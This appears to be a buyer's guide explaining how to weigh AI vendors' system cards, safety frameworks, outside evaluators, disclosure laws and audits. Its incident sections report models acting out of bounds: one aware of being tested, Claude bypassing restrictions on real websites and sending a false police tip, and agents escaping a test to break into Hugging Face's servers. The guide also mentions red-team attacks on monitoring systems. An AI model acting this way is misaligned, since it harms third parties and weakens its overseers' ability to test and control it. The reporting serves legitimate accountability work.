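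Launch dates put pressure on both vendors and outside testers. Apollo said its conclusions about Astra were weak because it had little time to test and because Astra was aware of being tested. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after launch because of a faulty configuration. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card two days after publication, partly because some charts were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The mislabeling matters because the two products have different safeguards. Buyers should keep a dated copy of any card they rely on and check its change log before signing a contract.

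Vendors test and report on their own models with a lot of money at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and reads the company's share-sale filing as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless AI speeds up its research. Delaying a strong model would be expensive. A vendor also has reasons to be honest, since a customer that discovers a hidden fault may leave, but this incentive is weaker for faults that customers can't easily discover.

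### How a result becomes a release decision

A safety framework is a vendor's own set of rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The vendor chooses which dangers to track, describes a level of ability that calls for more protection, and tests whether each new model reaches it. If a model does, staff check whether the protections are strong enough. The vendor then decides whether to release the model.

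GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework then required safeguards even for use inside OpenAI, so the company encrypted copies of the model, monitored every use that involved tools and paused work that didn't comply. It also released Astra to customers, with limits on hacking and more monitoring. OpenAI can therefore still sell a model rated "Critical", but the model needs strong protection.

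When a vendor announces that a model is "below our threshold", its staff have compared the model with the vendor's own description of that threshold and decided that it didn't fit. Another company could set the threshold elsewhere. Even a careful reader may not know how close the decision was. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its second biology threshold, but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have reached it. These thresholds also don't measure ordinary quality, so a model far below all of them can still make mistakes in routine work such as processing an invoice.

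A company that wants to release a model also writes the test the model has to pass, and it can change that test. Anthropic calls its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary, and three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. New evidence can justify a revision, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing the changes.

Anthropic also sets safety goals and judges whether it has met them. In February 2026, it promised to develop a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic judged the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. The comparison with outsiders' findings is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but it covered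 only the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

A decision about one model can depend on an earlier decision about another. In the July 24 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic supported its risk judgement by noting that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as a very low alignment risk. This comparison was only as reliable as the Fable 5 rating. Four days later, UK AISI stopped its tests after Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, attacked a real software project. Opus 5 itself did well in later simulations.

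### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. In the first, a single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, the pace of progress doubles from its baseline rate. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even more acceleration.

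The policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. Expectations matter because benchmark scores reflect finished research, so the company may have been working at the faster pace for months before the scores show that progress has doubled.

On November 9, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its share sale, the company said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the whole company. But someone who read only the system card could easily have missed the second statement.

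The evidence had been close for some time. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two, and the evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. An outsider with access to that version could check the number, but a forecast is harder to check, particularly as Anthropic did not name the future models or give their expected effect, and left some forecasts unpublished because they might help competitors.

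Anthropic kept selling all its products after meeting the threshold. Its policy calls for measures such as recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and testing alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For someone using Claude to summarise contracts, the product did not change between November 9 and November 11. The announcement matters more to a buyer signing a three-year deal, who can expect the models to change faster.

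### What the law requires vendors to publish

Some of this reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models more broadly and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Vendors can show that they comply with the EU act by following a voluntary code of practice.

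| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| For officials | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documents, full safety reports and incident reports |
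| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model. The report must cover intended uses, restrictions, the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why.

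SB 53 lets vendors set their own thresholds. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. California's attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but cannot use this law to make it adopt better ones. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban would not cover an inflated coding score, and customers can't sue under the act.

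The EU's penalties are much larger, and the European Commission has been able to impose them on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. But the most detailed safety report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and vendors that signed the code have to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies that build their own AI systems on a model are entitled to more under Article 53 of the act, including documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. A law firm that builds a contract-checking tool for its clients could ask for this documentation, but a firm that only subscribes to a finished chatbot probably could not.

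### Incident reports as evidence

Vendors also produce evidence when something goes wrong. This evidence often comes from real systems and people, so it avoids the problem of a model behaving differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI, for example, traced an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unusually hard problems from ExploitGym. It then built its decoy test, deliberately choosing tasks of that kind.

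On October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

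In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a buyer shouldn't assume that only the most capable models do things like this.

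A buyer can't calculate a failure rate from these reports unless the vendor also publishes how many tasks the model attempted. A longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily mean a worse product, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more. The delay in the police case shows that a model's action can go unnoticed for weeks even at the company that built it, and most customers have fewer people watching.

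Reporting laws would not have helped much here. SB 53's 15-day deadline applies to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify.

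## Assessments by independent evaluators

Vendors write their own system cards, so a buyer has good reason to look for a second opinion. How much an independent evaluator can find out depends largely on its access. A vendor may invite an evaluator to test a model before release or to study internal records. Others buy the same access as any customer, and some only review what others have published.

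An outside evaluator may still have ties to the vendor. *FLARE-AI*, a 2026 paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence, from those by a company's own staff, through those by contractors, to those by evaluators with no such ties. By that standard, a laboratory that a vendor pays to test its model is only partly independent.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who can change or block the text | What a buyer can learn |
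|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to test before release | Donors or the vendor | The evaluator, within the access the vendor allows | The vendor can usually remove confidential material | Risks that customers can't test for themselves |
| Working inside the company | Donors or the vendor | The evaluator and the vendor | Depends on the agreement | How the company controls its own models, and whether its public reports match its private evidence |
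| Buying ordinary access | The evaluator, its funders or its customers | The evaluator | Normally only the evaluator | How a product on sale does on fixed tests |
| Reviewing public evidence | The reviewer's employer or funders | The reviewer | Normally only the reviewer | Whether a vendor's claims are well supported |

### Invited evaluators

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

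That money lets METR criticise a vendor without losing its income. But it uses large amounts of computing that vendors provide free, and it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's consent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR labels as partnerships with developers. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, so every report on an American model was a partnership.

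The conditions on publishing have changed a lot. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, it asked readers not to describe that work as an audit. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that, by 2025, OpenAI let evaluators who tested a released model on their own publish without approval. It also recorded that those who had tested the model before release needed approval, and that OpenAI could redact confidential details.

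Such redactions can be harmless. METR's Lucas Sato said the text redacted from its GPT-5 report consisted of longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist and some background on an interim report. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning for a joint report on the risks from agents inside AI companies. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

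Vendors also invite specialists to test their models. OpenAI asked Apollo Research to look for deception in GPT-6 Astra, and asked Gray Swan to attack the model with hidden instructions. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. These groups know their subjects well and may design their own tests, but the vendor influences what gets tested by deciding whom to invite, what to show them and how much time they have.

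The vendor has this influence whether or not it pays. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations happen because a company opted in or commissioned them. An evaluator that depends on an invitation may not be invited again, and one that also depends on a fee has a clearer conflict of interest.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are AI developers, describes third-party assessments fairly narrowly, as a way to confirm a company's evaluations or claims, and to add expertise, "where appropriate". Such assessments are useful, but an evaluator who only checks a company's claims could miss a risk that the company never considered.

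An invited evaluator can tell a buyer about things customers can't test, such as how a model reasons when its safeguards are off. But the evaluator may have had only a few days for testing, and may have tested an earlier version than the one on sale. Most of these evaluations also focus on severe risks, so an accountant couldn't learn from a favourable METR report whether a model reads invoices correctly.

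### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

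*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see. The list includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or another language model can grade. METR was very uncertain about the figure and wouldn't have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

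The most important public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the models used to gain 10 points a year, they would gain 19 at the new rate. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about seven of the nine extra points.

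Other analyses gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger, or it may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Privileged access made a difference here because the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise no change in pace. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could make that argument. Mowshowitz puts the earlier public estimate at about 1.7, compared with 1.9 once the unreleased models are included.

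But readers can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

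Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival would gain a lot from knowing which research methods were working. But a company could use the same right to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers would have trouble telling the difference. METR's table reduces that risk but doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

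Anthropic also had some control over which questions METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff did not all agree about the evidence.

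#### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just under two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

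The public wording was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold.

For most buyers, the comparison of the two versions is more useful than the speed estimate because it is rare evidence of how a vendor's public account differs from its private one. The public account left out a doubt, present in the private one, that made the situation look less settled. This is relevant whenever a vendor confidently summarizes evidence it won't show.

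In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic invited METR back a few months later, and METR was willing to publish both reviews, which reflects well on both organisations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

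Some evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls these arrangements embedded assessments. The evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees do. The argument for them is that testing a model from outside shows little about how its developer uses it internally. In July, for example, OpenAI revealed that agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

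Early projects were short. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

On October 15, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement that gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures.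 METR can comment on whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Those terms restrict Anthropic more than the terms for the November report, which allowed it to redact anything non-public. METR had begun the assessment for that report two months before the October announcement. Future reports will show whether the new terms let METR publish more. That could depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets a category such as model architecture.

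Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't make them leave.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own shares in the company. Buyers should ask what other business Anthropic and an evaluator do together, particularly when the evaluator is a consulting firm that may advise clients on which AI products to use.

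Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that the quality of an assessment depends on the evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests, not only on deep access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her point about repeatability applies directly to METR's November case, because no one outside the company can repeat the redacted half.

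*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November, warns more broadly that embedded work on the companies' terms could become the normal model for independent evaluation and narrow it to questions that are useful to developers. That danger seems real, but without such access, nobody outside Anthropic could have compared its August report with the private version.

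### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a company depends on employees being willing to talk to it. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. They denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

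OpenAI said an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

According to Korbak, OpenAI said the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

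Both sides could be partly right, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's rules were clear, what the researchers shared, or whether the company would have treated a similar breach elsewhere the same way. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rule and a general description of the breach.

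The effect on evaluators may not depend on who is right. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. If so, evaluators who interview OpenAI staff will get more guarded answers, and readers of their reports won't know what the staff left out. METR still published a report on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, but it examined the system as it stood on or before July 21, so it isn't good evidence about how freely staff spoke in October.

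A buyer who relies on an embedded assessment can ask the vendor for its rules on staff contact with evaluators. Ideally, these rules would give employees written permission to answer evaluators' questions and specify who decides when information is too sensitive to share.

### Testers who buy access

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can choose its own tests, run them and publish the results without the vendor's invitation or approval. It can test the commercial product with its usual safeguards, which is normally what a buyer will get, but it can't switch those safeguards off or see unreleased models or internal records.

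Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the same tests on each model and combines the results into an index. It also compares prices and speeds. Because one organisation runs all the tests, its scores are easier to compare than figures from two system cards. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first when run at its highest effort setting, on a page titled *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

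Fable 5.2 might not keep first place on the Artificial Analysis index if a firm runs it at lower effort to save money. The ranking also depends on how the index weights its tests, as does CAISI's overall score. Artificial Analysis is a business, so buyers should check whether its customers include the vendors it ranks.

Epoch AI also publishes benchmark results, and it used such scores to compare open-weight and closed models on hacking. An evaluator that buys access to a model can still have financial ties to its developer. OpenAI commissioned most of the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to them, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. Because of the risk of contamination, a buyer should find out who has seen a benchmark before relying on it.

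The test set-up can also limit what a tester finds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. An agent that works for hours needs tools and a good scaffold, and a tester with a small budget may not build one as good as the vendor's. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the point is correct. A low score from such a test may mean that the agent had poor tools.

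This is often the most useful independent evidence for buyers who want to compare ordinary abilities. Specialists could go further. An association of tax advisers, for instance, could write 200 questions from its members' work, buy access to five products and publish the error rates. The test would cost much less than a METR evaluation and would measure accuracy on tax work, which METR doesn't assess.

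### Reviews of public evidence

Evaluators can make some useful checks without access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it would give the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

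In June, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find on the question. Its researchers distinguished between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it (turning it into a working attack), two abilities that the debate often mixed together. They found a large jump in exploitation, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

The practical gain in discovery was unclear. Organisations in Project Glasswing had reported many more flaws, but they were also spending much more to find them, as the summary on jc-aiwiki explains. Suppose a team spends $1 million and finds 100 flaws, then spends $10 million with a new model and finds 600. The total is six times as high, but each flaw costs about $16,700 instead of $10,000. The new model might still be better, because the team had already found the easiest flaws, but the totals alone wouldn't show it.

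This matters to a company that wants a model to check its own code, since it would mainly be paying for discovery. The company would have learned little about that ability from Anthropic's general message of a leap in hacking. Epoch AI published the review on June 11, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the evidence concerned the earlier Mythos Preview, but the researchers expected their conclusions to hold for Mythos 5.

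A reviewer can also compare what vendors disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and notes which details of its methods each company included or left out. All three models are old now, but a buyer could use the same approach on two current system cards by listing what it needs to know and marking what each card leaves out.

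The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies from A+ to F. Its reviewers assess areas such as risk assessment, current harms, and governance. Some of their evidence comes from a survey of companies about whistleblowing, external testing, and their internal use of models. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has its own views about what deserves a good grade. A grade may help a buyer choose which vendor to question more closely, but a company with a good grade can still sell a product that is bad at a particular job.

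Reviews like these cost little and anyone can check them, but they are limited by what vendors and testers chose to publish. Epoch AI could correct for a surge in spending that it knew about, but it couldn't have corrected for a failed test if Anthropic had withheld the result.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluation that finds a problem helps a buyer more if the vendor then fixes it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how often vendors fix the problems evaluators find, in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

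The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers. Each finding had to be based on evidence and describe a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 findings, or 86%. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

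The 86% figure may include problems that companies fixed, because a vendor that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If vendors had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study's result would be the same. Vendors also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

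Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some fixes quiet, since a detailed description can help an attacker look for a way around them. But they could still confirm a fix without explaining it. The study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the public usually can't tell whether a vendor acted. For a buyer, this is nearly as inconvenient as inaction, because the buyer can't assume that a published weakness has been fixed.

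According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said after the October exercise there that it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as medicines, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up.

Until vendors adopt something similar, a buyer can do a small version itself by collecting the adverse findings on the model it is considering and asking the vendor what changed after each one, in which version, and who retested it. If nobody outside the vendor has retested a weakness that matters to the buyer, the buyer should try the original attack on the product before signing.

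## Audits and certificates of the company's practices

Vendors' sales teams often answer questions about trust with audit reports and certificates. Most of these documents cover the company's practices, such as how it limits access to customer data, approves changes to its software and responds to incidents.

### How an audit works

An audit starts with criteria, the written requirements that the auditor judges the company against. One might be that only authorised staff can reach customer data. The company describes its controls, the measures it takes to meet the requirements, such as closing employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. The company and the auditor also agree on the scope, meaning which products, systems and offices the audit covers. The scope may exclude a chatbot that the company launched last month.

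The auditor then gathers evidence, usually from a sample because there are too many records to read. Suppose the company was late closing the accounts of 2% of employees who left. An auditor who checks 25 of those employees at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no late closures (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), and one who checks 60 still has about a 30% chance. Sampling is therefore good at finding controls that fail often but can easily miss rare failures.

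The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met the criteria, and qualifies that opinion if there were serious exceptions. The opinion covers a particular date or period, so a report on the year to June doesn't cover a change the vendor made the following September.

The table shows how the same events would affect an audit of access and change controls and a test of the model's accuracy.

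| Event | Audit of controls | Accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee's account stays open for three months | Exception | No effect |
| An engineer changes the system prompt without approval, and the answers improve | Exception | Higher score |
| The model misreads a date in one letter out of 20 | No effect | Lower score |
| The vendor approves and records an update that makes the answers worse | No effect | Lower score |

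### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is an audit designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for companies that handle other companies' data. The current criteria are in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), whose title lists the five categories an audit can cover. Only security is required, and companies design their own controls, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Two vendors with SOC 2 reports can therefore have had quite different audits. For example, the report on ANS's managed IT service (2025) applies only the security criteria.

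A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much better evidence. The result is a licensed accountant's report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. The useful parts of the report are the exceptions, the controls that customers have to operate themselves, and any suppliers the audit left out. A software firm that builds on another company's model may have left that company out of its audit.

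An audit of "processing integrity" may not cover invented facts, although the name suggests it would. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, describes processing integrity as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised "to meet the entity's objectives". For payroll software, the objective is to pay people the right amount. A language model vendor could define its objective as sending each request to the approved model and returning the whole answer to the right customer, which an auditor can check without assessing whether the answer is true.

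AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027 on a proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria (isaacobannon (2026), *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published on December 18, 2023 (IEC, 2023). ISO describes it as requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and continually improving" an AI management system, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines. The auditor looks for things like an assessment of AI risks, a named person in charge of each risk, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers.

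The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. A company chooses its own objectives and decides which of the listed controls apply, giving reasons for any it excludes. It can find that its model sometimes invents facts, decide that the rate is acceptable if users get a warning, record the decision and keep its certificate.

The standard also applies to organisations that only use AI. A software supplier's certificate may cover how the supplier manages a model it rents, so buyers should read the scope printed on the certificate.

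Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes BSI as the first certifier that UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, accredited for this standard. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* page lists what the recent rules for certifiers cover, including how long an audit should take, follow-up visits and when to withdraw a certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

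### FedRAMP authorisation

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, checks the security of cloud services that US government agencies use. Its criteria come from NIST's catalogue of security controls, and services that handle more sensitive information must meet more of them. On the traditional route, an accredited assessor reviews the vendor's documents, scans the systems for known weaknesses and tries to break in. An agency official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and authorises the service for that agency. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, and the vendor must keep reporting on its security.

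This examination is more hands-on than many audits, but the assessor attacks the cloud service and does not check the model's answers. An authorisation also applies only within a defined boundary, which may include a vendor's government edition but exclude the ordinary commercial edition or a newly released feature.

### A certified vendor whose model invents facts

Suppose a pension administrator uses an AI tool to summarise 4,000 letters a month, and 200 of the summaries (5%) contain a fact that was not in the letter. The vendor has a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report covering security, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a FedRAMP authorisation.

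The SOC 2 auditor checked who could access the letters and whether engineers got approval for changes. All 200 letters went to the approved model, and the summaries came back to the right customer. One summary contained a false sentence about a widow's pension, but the auditor had no exception to report because the error was not an unauthorised disclosure.

The ISO auditor found that the vendor had listed invented facts as a risk, tested for them, set a target of under 8% and told customers to check summaries before acting on them. Managers reviewed the figures every quarter. The tool's rate is 5%, which meets the target. If the vendor had never considered the problem, the auditor could have objected to the missing process, but not to the 200 summaries. The FedRAMP assessor found that the servers were properly configured and the data was encrypted, and both findings are still true.

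The vendor has not breached the terms of any of the three. That would change if it had promised customers an error rate of at most 1% and included processing integrity in the SOC 2 audit, because the auditor would then have a stated objective to test. The administrator could also put an error limit in its contract. For now, the administrator has good evidence that members' letters are reasonably well protected, but no evidence about whether the summaries are right.

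### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1 is meant to certify the agent as well as the company. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that it is one small company's commercial initiative. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, counts more than 50 safeguards in six areas. Certificates last a year, and outside testers attack the agent every quarter, for example with hidden instructions. Auditors check the company's safeguards.

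Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that the audit firm Schellman had certified its agents under AIUC-1. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, followed in November (Bramwell (2026), *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). In October, AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 audit (Bramwell (2026), *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lets certified companies display a mark in its registry of cloud providers, which makes them easier to find but adds no testing.

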